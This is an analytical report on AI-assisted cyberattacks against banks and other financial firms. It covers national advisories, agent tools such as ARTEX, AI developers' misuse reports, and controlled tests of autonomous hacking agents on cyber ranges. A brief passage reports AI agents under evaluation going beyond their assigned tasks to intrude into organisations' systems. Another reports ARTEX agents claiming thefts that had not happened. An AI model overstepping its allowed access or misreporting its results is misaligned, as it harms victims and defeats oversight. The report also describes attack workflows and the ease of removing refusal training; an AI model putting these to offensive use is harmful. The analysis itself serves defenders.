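The IANS story ends with a report that several Indian lenders suffered cyberattacks in October, including State Bank of India, AU Small Finance Bank and the microfinance lender Spandana Sphoorty. (State Bank of India is a commercial bank, unlike the State Bank of Pakistan.) A reader could easily assume that Crafty Falcon attacked all three.

The story does not attribute that connection to CERT-In, and none of the other reports on the advisories names a victim of the campaign. A Business Today headline calls the State Bank of India incident a data breach, while the advisories are mainly about stolen money. Mint mentions another case, in which intruders traded through customers' accounts at the investment platform Stockal, but only to illustrate the risk to customers. The three lenders may have been among the firms that reported to CERT-In, but nothing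 public shows that the agency has tied them to the campaign.

### Bangladesh's alert and the Chilean case

On 17 November Bangladesh's government response team, BGD e-GOV CIRT (2026), published the alert *AI-Assisted Autonomous Cyber Attacks Targeting Digital Banking and Financial Services*. It focuses on two cases abroad, which Ajker Patrika describes most fully.

The first concerns Tanner Servicios Financieros, a Chilean finance company. La Tercera's *A un año de su licencia Tanner Banco Digital alista línea* (2026) ("A year after its licence, Tanner Banco Digital prepares a bond line") describes it as the parent of a small digital bank that opened in October 2025 and lends to businesses. The World Bank's investment arm owns 5.87% of the parent company.

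Intruders got into Tanner through a flaw in one application, which let them run their own commands on the company's systems. They collected passwords and other access details and used them to reach the company's databases, its cloud storage and the systems that manage users' identities. The intrusion extended to 23 linked database servers in at least five countries. The intruders gained access to more than 15.6 million records, including customers' financial records, employees' personal details and internal documents.

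The 15.6 million records are database entries, and one loan can produce dozens of them, so the figure does not mean that 15.6 million people lost their data. Access to a record also does not mean that anyone copied it. Neither Ajker Patrika nor Prothom Alo, another Bangladeshi newspaper, reports that anyone took money from Tanner.

In the second case, attackers prepared a malicious website theme (a package that controls how a site looks) for Dengoo.kz, an online lender in Kazakhstan. The theme contained a hidden program that would have let them control the site's server remotely. Investigators could not confirm that the program ever ran there, so the case may not have been an intrusion.

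It is unclear who those investigators were. Ajker Patrika attributes some of the findings to the Bangladeshi team, while the agency's summary refers only to "the investigation". The evidence included 3,732 files in three open online directories and four control panels for ARTEX, an AI tool that CERT-In also names. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, found 32 open directories on attackers' servers running ARTEX. No source connects Censys with the Tanner case. Neither Bangladeshi newspaper quotes Tanner or a Chilean authority, so the account of the intrusion depends on how unnamed investigators interpreted the files.

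No victim was known in Bangladesh, but an official told Prothom Alo that such attacks were happening in South Asia. The official did not name a country, though India is the most likely one.

### How investigators decide that an attack used AI

Investigators cannot tell from a stolen record whether a person or a program took it, so they have to infer the use of AI from other evidence, some of which is much stronger than the rest.

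At least in public, the Indian and Bangladeshi agencies relied on the names of tools. CERT-In identified ARTEX, PentAGI, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI in the incidents it analysed, and the Bangladeshi team found ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. Security professionals use some of these tools for authorised testing, and the Bangladeshi team cautioned that finding one on a network does not by itself prove an attack. Investigators have to establish who was using it and why.

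The appearance of CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX in both the Indian and the Chilean cases is weak evidence that the same people were responsible, because the two tools are often found together. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that Censys found both on 70 machines.

Records of what the attacker asked the AI to do are far stronger evidence. The security company CrowdStrike found some in the South Korean case, where newspaper accounts mentioned only traces of ARTEX on a server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), the attacker had left directories open to the internet, where CrowdStrike found ARTEX configuration files and session histories from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. A document in Chinese contained instructions for the AI model on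 how to test systems for weaknesses. CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker had used ARTEX mainly to find vulnerabilities and break into particular services.

The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike considered the server running ARTEX "likely responsible" for the attacks, but had only moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. In one session, the user supplied personal details and asked for a résumé presenting the campaign's results. CrowdStrike thought the details probably belonged to the attacker but could not be sure.

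Speed is weaker evidence of AI use. On 13 November the FBI warned that some intrusions with ARTEX had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026). But a skilled person who already knows about a flaw can also be fast, and ordinary scripts run at machine speed. A three-hour intrusion therefore supports a finding of AI use only when investigators have also recovered the tool.

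Researchers also look for signs of AI use in how attackers write their programs. In an April attack on Mexico's transport sector, Unit 42 (2026), the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw the trial and error typical of work with a language model. In the same research, it found nine versions of one tool made within about two hours. Cyber Security News (2026) notes that such rapid revision is consistent with help from an AI model but does not prove that a model wrote every file.

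In November the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa reported fraudulent transfers of about €100 million from one of its own accounts, some of which it blocked. Its president thought the attackers had probably used advanced AI models, but nobody has published evidence of this, according to El Espectador's *Lo que puede hacer para evitar fraudes en tiempos de inteligencia artificial* ("What you can do to avoid fraud in times of artificial intelligence").

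The victim and the investigator can also disagree about whether an intrusion happened. In February 2026 the Israeli company Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Anthropic's Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies. Mexico's tax authority checked its access logs and found no evidence of a breach, and the electoral institute had not identified one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026). Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. It could see what its customer had asked Claude to do. The Mexican agencies could not see those requests, but they had their own system logs, which may not have recorded everything.

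Victims in India have had the same difficulty. About two weeks before the November advisories, CERT-In described cases in which AI agents had got into Indian organisations' systems. The organisations had not been able to detect the intrusions themselves, and learned of them because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them. Some of the agents were under evaluation and had gone beyond their assigned tasks, so not every case was a crime. But a firm that can miss an intrusion completely will also struggle to tell whether AI was involved, and the absence of a reported Pakistani victim is less reassuring than it sounds.

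The best evidence comes from attackers who carelessly left their servers open. More careful criminals may use AI just as much without leaving evidence, or may use it quite differently, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common such attacks are.

### What people still did

CERT-In wrote that the tools it had identified could carry out whole attacks with limited human involvement. It is unclear from the press accounts how much of each Indian theft the tools carried out, though people presumably had to arrange the mule accounts and collect the money.

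Researchers at the security company Check Point could see more clearly how operators and agents divided the work, because they found ten ARTEX installations that exposed their full databases. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the operators typically set a goal and then did little except check progress or occasionally change priorities. In one campaign against cryptocurrency targets, the agents exchanged 400,791 messages while pursuing 292 objectives, or almost 1,400 per objective, with no further instructions from the operator.

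The campaign made no money. The agents found serious weaknesses, but they sometimes treated a successful API response as proof that they had stolen cryptocurrency when they had not. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents attacking its decoy systems in October and early November, but could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. Investigators should therefore check any successes listed in an agent's log against the victims' own systems.

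Other attackers have used AI to steal payment card data. In late November the security company SOCRadar reported finding a server that held 737,793 stolen card numbers, of which 400,250 were still valid. The attackers had targeted payment companies in Britain, Spain and Russia. According to TechRadar's *Thousands of Visa and Mastercard payment cards and CVVs stolen* (2026), they gave one AI tool a single instruction to look for weaknesses, at an average cost of about $3 per target, and then used Cairn, one of the four tools CERT-In named, to break in and take the data. People still decided what was worth stealing, and they skipped online shops that never receive customers' card details.

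In South Korea, too, the attacker needed help with the business side and asked Claude where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data. In another ARTEX campaign, CrowdStrike found instructions in Mandarin with timestamps in China's time zone. Caracol Radio's *Así funciona la herramienta de IA que los hackers están usando* (2026) ("This is how the AI tool hackers are using works") treats these as evidence that a person was taking part.

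These cases suggest that AI now does much of the searching and breaking in, while people still choose the targets and make money from the results. The Indian thefts fit that pattern, but CERT-In has not published enough to confirm it.

### What the agencies kept back

The press accounts of CERT-In's advisories contain no victims' names, dates of individual thefts or extracts from the attackers' logs. The agency may have good reasons to withhold these details, since firms might stop reporting incidents if doing so put their names in the newspapers, and details of an unrepaired weakness would help the next attacker. The firms that received the restricted advisories probably know more than the public.

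Private companies have also disclosed few details. On 6 November Microsoft reported that a criminal group it believes operates from Cambodia had been using ARTEX since October against financial institutions, mostly in Southeast Asia. Microsoft did not disclose the victims, how many intrusions succeeded or the losses, according to Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á* ("Hackers use free AI to target Southeast Asian banks"). The security company Straiker described a group that had used several AI models against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America, also without naming any banks. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) ("Group linked to Mexico that used Claude and Grok under investigation") cautions that the accusations and the scale of the damage need independent corroboration.

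The same caution applies to Crafty Falcon, though less strongly. CERT-In has incident reports from the firms that lost money and does not sell security products, so it is a good source on whether the thefts happened and how the money was moved out. Its statement that AI tools carried them out is plausible, especially given the better-documented South Korean case, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

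### How far the cases support NCERT's warning

The Indian campaign supports NCERT's concern about APIs and payment systems. It also produced several of the signs that NCERT told banks to watch for, among them unusual API requests, abnormal transactions and unauthorised access to payment systems. NCERT's advice covers some stages of the thefts better than others:

| Stage of the Indian thefts | Closest advice to banks in press accounts of NCERT's warning |
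|---|---|
| Entry through unpatched software or a test system | Review the security of APIs, applications and outside connections |
| Payment instructions sent with the firm's own credentials | Watch for abnormal API activity |
| One-rupee test, then larger transfers | Watch for abnormal transaction patterns |
| Deletion of transaction records | Check transactions independently |

The table omits MFA and limits on automated logins, although both are prominent in NCERT's advice. The thieves in the Indian case did not need customers' passwords because they sent orders directly to the payment system, so MFA on customers' accounts would have done little against this kind of theft. Many of the credentials they stole were ones that programs use to identify themselves to other programs, and a program cannot approve a prompt on a phone. MFA on employees' and administrators' accounts would still block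 some of the ways in.

Prompt software updates would probably have done more. The general review that NCERT asked banks to carry out may include updating, but the Indian and Chilean cases suggest that banks need to be told to update as explicitly as utilities were.

Some evidence still supports NCERT's emphasis on logins, although the best-documented example did not involve a bank. In October, attackers whom Microsoft links to China used the AI tool ARTEX against customers of ConnectWise, an American supplier of IT management software. They tried up to 2,900 passwords a minute, or 174,000 an hour, about a third of the botnet's rate in the worked example of credential stuffing. UA.News' *Over 800 exposed Artex systems found online*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that many attacks linked to the tool relied on weak or known passwords and missing MFA.

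The reported harm in India, Chile and South Korea was mostly stolen money or data, and none of the reports describes attackers showing customers false balances. NCERT's three scenarios leave out theft, so a Pakistani bank that prepared only for them would be least ready for what happened in India.

NCERT issued its advisory the day after CERT-In named Crafty Falcon, but no report on either advisory links the two warnings. The accounts of NCERT's warning do not mention India, Crafty Falcon or any of the four tools, and the Indian reports do not mention Pakistan. NCERT may have read the Indian advisories, or both agencies may have been reacting to the attacks in South Korea a month earlier. Criminals have attacked financial firms in neighbouring India in some of the ways NCERT described, but those thefts are not evidence that the same attackers have reached Pakistan.

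## What AI developers and security monitors have counted

NCERT said that attackers' use of AI was growing. Individual thefts in India or South Korea cannot establish this, because showing growth requires counting the same thing in the same way at two different times. The companies best placed to do this are those that run AI models, which can see some of what criminals ask for, and those that run email, cloud and login systems, which see the attacks arrive.

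### What four companies can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out in September and describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) came out in February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report, came out on 16 November, eleven days after NCERT's advisory. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026.

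| Company | How it detects misuse | What it describes | Financial firms and stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated checks and investigators look at how people use its model, Claude | Six groups, in the part on cyber operations | Payment card records, financial technology firms, many stolen credentials |
| OpenAI | It looks at how people use its own models | Three chapters on scams, one on "virtual targeting", four on influence operations | Scams, but no break-in at a bank |
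| Google | It investigates break-ins, tracks known groups and monitors its own platforms | Particular groups and tools | Stolen passwords are still a usual way in |
| Microsoft | It collects signals from its products and investigates break-ins | Mostly percentages of intrusions | Stolen credentials feature in many intrusions |

Anthropic's cases come closest to the attacks NCERT described. One suspected affiliate of the criminal collective ShinyHunters used rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Most of the collective's intrusions began with stolen or exposed credentials. In one, the attackers used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The group also took millions of payment card records from a technology provider.

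The same report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms. The criminal set up fake identity-check pages that passed the victim's answers to the real service and captured the verified session, much as real-time phishing captures a bank's login codes. Anthropic does not identify a bank as the victim in any of the six cases, although one espionage group's roughly fifty targets included financial organisations.

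Each company's view of criminal AI use has large gaps. A criminal can run an open-weight model, whose files anybody can download, on a private computer, leaving no account for a developer to watch or close. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also warns that attackers may use different companies' models at different points in an operation, so each developer sees only part of it.

Researchers at the security company Hunt.io discovered a campaign against governments and financial organisations when they found an exposed server containing the attackers' scripts, logs and phishing pages. The researchers named two models, Claude and DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's models are open-weight. ADGM (2026), a financial centre in Abu Dhabi, described the campaign to its member firms in July.

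A developer can mistake a criminal for a customer, even on its own platform. A French-speaking activist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign using only access keys stolen from paying users, so the requests seemed to come from those users. The number of cases developers report is therefore a minimum. Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases for its report, so they are not typical of what criminals do with AI.

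### Whether criminals are using AI more

The best published evidence of a trend is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

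Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of people using AI for attacks is growing, but this figure doesn't show that, because it is a share of a sample of accounts they selected for having enough detail. If the total number of malicious accounts had halved between the two periods, a rise from 33.5% to 56.1% would mean fewer risky accounts than before. The researchers also accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. They show more convincingly that the people they caught were using AI for more dangerous work.

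Two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, though these had the highest average risk scores. Credential stuffing was about as common among the least dangerous users as among the most dangerous. Between the two halves of the year, phishing activity fell by 8.6%, while the listing of accounts on a target's systems, which usually happens after a break-in, rose by 8.9%. If the sample is representative, criminals were using AI less to obtain passwords and more for what they do after breaking in.

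Google's analysts changed their view during 2026. In February they had seen no "paradigm shift", according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. By May Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a move towards "industrial-scale" use, and its November report has "Crosses a Significant Threshold" in the title. These are judgements, but the same team made them with much the same sources, so the change is more informative than a single alarming report.

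The February report also describes a China-based espionage group that had used Google's Gemini model to compile information on individuals in Pakistan. The case confirms that AI has been used against people there, but for espionage rather than an attack on a bank.

The November report describes a system called exploit_agent, which Google's analysts found on an exposed server. The system compares a program's code before and after a security update to identify the flaw the update fixed, then writes an attack on that flaw and launches it at sites that have not yet updated. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports that the system worked without human help but left conspicuous traces. Its targets appear to have been French media, entertainment and education websites. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre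 la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* ("Google issues worrying warning about AI in the hands of cybercriminals"), it used both commercial models and locally run ones, which no developer could have monitored.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, making the assumption in its title. This is the broadest statement about how common AI has become among attackers. He may well be right, since office workers, students and programmers use AI too, and criminals have no reason to abstain. But if every attacker uses AI for something, it is more useful to know how much it helps them, which Hultquist's statement doesn't measure.

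### Bots and automated logins

Login attacks are easier to count, because a server can record every attempt. Microsoft's 2026 report says the company analysed about 31 million "identity risk detections", or automatic flags on suspicious accounts or logins, on an average day. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) put the figure at 38 million a year earlier. A flag is not necessarily an attack, and Microsoft could have changed what it flags, but the 18% fall is some evidence against the idea that AI has brought a flood of login attacks.

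In contrast to the newer figures, identity attacks rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and more than 97% of them were attacks on passwords, according to The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks*. Microsoft counted attacks for this figure and risk detections for the others, so they cannot be combined into one trend.

None of these numbers measures AI use, because an old script and an AI agent can leave the same login records. Microsoft's count of blocked sign-ups combines bot-driven and fake accounts, and a person can create a fake account by hand, so it does not measure automation alone. None of the figures shows how many hijacked devices took part, so they give little indication of botnet size. NCERT's claim about AI-driven logins therefore rests on assumption, although automated logins are clearly very common.

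Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that 23% of the intrusions Microsoft's staff investigated began with phishing, up from 7% a year earlier. The share that began with attacks on software exposed to the internet rose from 15% to 24%. Of the intrusions that began with a valid account, 18.4% involved password spraying, in which a program tries a few common passwords on many accounts.

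Some of the rise in phishing may come from how investigators classified the cases. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that other social engineering, meaning other ways of deceiving people, fell from 15% to 7% over the same period. Together the two categories rose from 22% to 30%, much less than phishing alone. A rise in phishing is still what one would expect from AI, which makes convincing messages easy to produce. Microsoft thinks AI is a likely cause of the increases in phishing and software attacks, but it has not counted how many of the messages or attacks involved a model.

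In Microsoft's data, government bodies received 27% of attacks, IT companies 17%, and research and academia 14%, so the share for financial firms, including banks, was no higher than 14%.

### Pakistan's attack counts

The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, the country's telecoms regulator, has described attacks there as AI-powered. According to ProPakistani's *Pakistan Hit by Wave of AI Cyber Attacks*, which summarises the regulator's 2024–25 cybersecurity report, its monitoring centre processed more than 10,000 critical alerts, escalated about 1,500 incidents and blocked 534 malicious internet addresses and domains. In April and May 2025 it also recorded around 25 attacks that flood a service with traffic to knock it offline.

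An alert means only that something may be wrong, so the 1,500 escalated incidents better indicate what the centre's staff took seriously. ProPakistani's account does not explain how the regulator decided that AI was involved. The main ways in were phishing, credential stuffing, unpatched systems and the misuse of remote access, all of which criminals and spies used long before they had capable AI models. The regulator may have had evidence that it did not publish, but the публic figures do not show that the attacks used AI. The figures also come mainly from telecoms and government networks, and the regulator did not list banks among the most frequently targeted sectors.

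IANS's *Over 5 million cyberattacks hit Pakistan amid digital expansion* (2026) gives a much larger total of over 5 million for the first three quarters of 2025. The news agency took the figure from a report by an outlet called Maldives Insight, and in its story it did not identify who counted the attacks, define an attack or mention AI.

The story also reports more than 166,000 attacks with banking malware and 126,000 spyware incidents, which are the sort of thing security software counts when it blocks a harmful file on a computer or phone. If the 5 million is a count of the same kind, most of the "attacks" were probably files or web pages that did no damage. The story also cites official figures of just over 500 cybersecurity incidents in Pakistan in all of 2025, up about a fifth from 410 in 2024. That is roughly one official incident for every 10,000 of the reported attacks.

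What is counted matters more than how large the count is. Microsoft's systems produce 5 million identity risk detections worldwide in about four hours. A Pakistani bank can learn very little about its own risk from the 5 million figure, and nothing about AI.

### More flaws and the same share exploited

AI's effect is easier to see in the records of software flaws. The French technology site Clubic reported that more than 100,000 flaws had been logged in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic cited the security company VulnCheck, which attributed most of the surge to AI. Microsoft had estimated 72,000 for the whole year, according to Help Net Security, although the two totals may not come from the same list.

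Many of the people who find flaws are defenders, who report them so the software's maker can fix them. A surge in recorded flaws is therefore evidence that AI is good at finding them, but only indirect evidence about criminals. The share of flaws that somebody exploits is the relevant figure for criminal activity, and it stayed near 1.4%.

Even if the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stays level, there can be many more attacks when more flaws are recorded. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 700 flaws in a year with 50,000 recorded and 1,400 in a year with 100,000, so a bank's security staff would have twice as many dangerous flaws to check for. The share for 2026 could also rise later, because attackers have had only days or weeks to exploit the flaws recorded in the autumn.

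Google's data show a similar pattern. The numbers of disclosed flaws and of exploits (programs or methods that take advantage of flaws) both nearly doubled between January and August 2026, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* ("Google warns"). Zero-day exploits, which use a flaw before the vendor has released a fix, increased more slowly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, before jumping to 22 in August.

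Google says AI helps most with flaws that the maker has already repaired, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to see where to look, while an unknown flaw could be anywhere. This explanation fits the figures. Zero-days jumped in one month, but that is too little evidence to show that the difference is disappearing. Google's explanation strengthens the case for banks to install updates promptly.

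Counts of exploits can also overstate the number of real threats. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed demonstrations of how to attack them appeared online. Google's analysts think AI models probably wrote them, and many did not work. Defenders still had to check them, so AI added to their workload.

### A real shift or old attacks under a new name

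There is little disagreement about the attackers' methods. Anthropic found nothing in its cases that was new to defenders, and Google and Microsoft reached much the same conclusion. Clubic's *Microsoft prévient et alerte* (2026) ("Microsoft warns and raises the alarm") reports that 73.3% of attempted break-ins in Microsoft's data targeted people or their credentials, as one might have expected before AI. The dispute is over whether using old methods faster, and against more victims, creates a new threat.

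Anthropic argues that it does, because AI has cut the labour that an attack requires. The French-speaking activist, working alone, targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. The Russian-speaking criminal found one method that worked and tried it on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Hultquist argues similarly in Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* that attackers are exploiting known weaknesses more quickly and on a much larger scale. On this view, a small bank that didn't justify a week of a skilled criminal's time may now be worth attacking, because an AI agent could do the work in an afternoon.

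The same companies' data also supports a sceptical view. Suspicious logins at Microsoft fell, and only 6.5% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used AI to move through a victim's network. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found criminals fitting AI into their existing ways of working "rather than building new workflows around AI". The Pakistani regulator's figures also show how easily an official body can call familiar attacks AI-powered.

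The sceptic's figures are good, but they predate the attacks in South Korea. OpenAI's finding dates from October 2025, the accounts in Anthropic's study end in March 2026, and Microsoft's data stop in June. Criminals have used ARTEX since at least August, with financial firms among the targets, according to an FBI alert described in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026).

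The evidence for a shift is more recent but less systematic, since much of it consists of striking cases that the companies selected. The companies also have a commercial interest in reporting a shift. Google announced an AI defence product alongside its November report, and Microsoft recommends that customers buy the kind of AI-based protection it sells.

On balance, the evidence favors a real change in speed and scale, particularly in attacks on unpatched software and in what intruders do after they get in. NCERT was probably right that attackers are using AI more. The data give much less support to its emphasis on logins, because nobody has published a count that separates AI agents from ordinary bots, and the largest available count fell.

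## What controlled tests of AI hacking agents show

In a controlled test, researchers choose the AI model, set the goal and record every step. Nobody sees the whole of a real attack, so counts of attacks and banned accounts can't show how much an AI model helps a criminal. Tests from 2026 provide good evidence for some of the abilities NCERT attributed to AI, namely reconnaissance, finding vulnerabilities and coordinating attacks, but not for attacking customers' logins.

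Much of this evidence comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to plan an attack and carry out many steps in the right order. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds some of the hardest ranges. Its staff give the agent a goal and let it work without human help.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones imitates a company network with about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

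By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing 6 of 10 runs, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs. The April version had failed that test because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network in front of the industrial equipment, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

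AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route through the network deliberately left for models to find. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its machines run protective software, and administrators have a separate workstation. The agents started with a connection to the network but no username or password, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems.

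| Range | Model | Runs completed in full |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

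All three models in the Zero Energy test are OpenAI's. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared this with the five months AISI had spent on the range. That comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would need because, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, AISI spent those months building the test rather than trying to pass it.

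With only ten or twelve runs, luck can affect the results. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still succeed 12 times in a row about one time in twenty, and the improvement from 3 to 6 successful runs on The Last Ones could be partly luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors, although AISI thinks the older model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

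The two Astra models also worked differently from earlier ones, forming hypotheses about the network, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its other ranges. As recently as June 2026, *AgentCyberRange*, an open set of simulated networks for testing agents, found that the best systems could complete some realistic attack tasks but were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

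A mistake in the set-up made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended by giving the agents more access to internal systems at the start. They began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold, so the result is strong evidence of what agents can do inside a network but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI had also removed the models' safeguards and turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons. But AISI calls the results a floor, since a bigger budget, better software around the model or a person steering it could improve them.

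### Why small gains in reliability matter

An attack with many essential steps fails if any one of them fails. Suppose it has 12 steps and an agent succeeds at each with the same probability:

| Success at each step | Success at all 12 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 28% |
| 97% | 69% |
| 99% | 89% |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 90% to 97% would look like a modest gain in a test of single skills, but it more than doubles the number of attacks the agent completes. The effect is stronger over the 32 steps of The Last Ones. If those steps were all equally hard, an agent would need about a 96% chance of success on each one to finish 3 runs in 10, and about 98% to finish 6 in 10.

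Real steps vary in difficulty, and agents tend to get stuck at particular ones. If an agent notices a failure and can make a second, equally good attempt, its chance of completing a step rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing all 12 rises from 28% to 89%. Knowing when a step has failed therefore matters a lot. The ARTEX agents that mistook a successful API response for stolen cryptocurrency lacked this ability, and a more skilful agent that made the same mistake would still have stolen nothing.

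*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that progress through a range rose by a similar amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can therefore get further with the same model by spending more on computing.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and the next models it tested, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend. AISI did not know whether this was a new, faster trend.

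### Finding and exploiting flaws

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them, without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. AISI's result supports the rating on the second criterion.

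Scores for exploiting flaws depend heavily on which flaws are in the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on a technology company's blog. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have seen discussions of the older ones in its training data. Even the lower score is worrying for a bank that is slow to install updates, because an attacker may need only one flaw that works.

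The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%. Most of the tests measured individual skills. Irregular concluded that criminals could use the model to do real damage, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

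That seems to conflict with the results from Zero Energy, which AISI describes as hardened. The agents' head start in Zero Energy could explain the difference, or Irregular may set a higher standard for "fully hardened". A typical company network would probably not meet either standard.

### Agents against professional testers

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent system, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine real vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid.

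Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. It was good at searching systematically and working on many machines at once, which suits reconnaissance. But the agents raised more false alarms than the people did and struggled with programs that need a mouse and a screen.

Existing agent systems such as OpenAI's Codex did worse than most of the professionals. The software that organises a model's work can evidently matter a lot, and criminals now have free software of this kind in ARTEX. The study dates from December 2025, so its agents used much weaker models than those that solved Zero Energy. But it measured how well the agents found weaknesses, not whether they could use them to steal.

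### Who can use a capable model

AISI tested the Astra models without the safeguards OpenAI applies to the public versions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests where people try to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can rephrase a refused request, but each attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice and close the account.

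No one controls who can use an open-weight model once its files are public. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the files can often easily undo this training.

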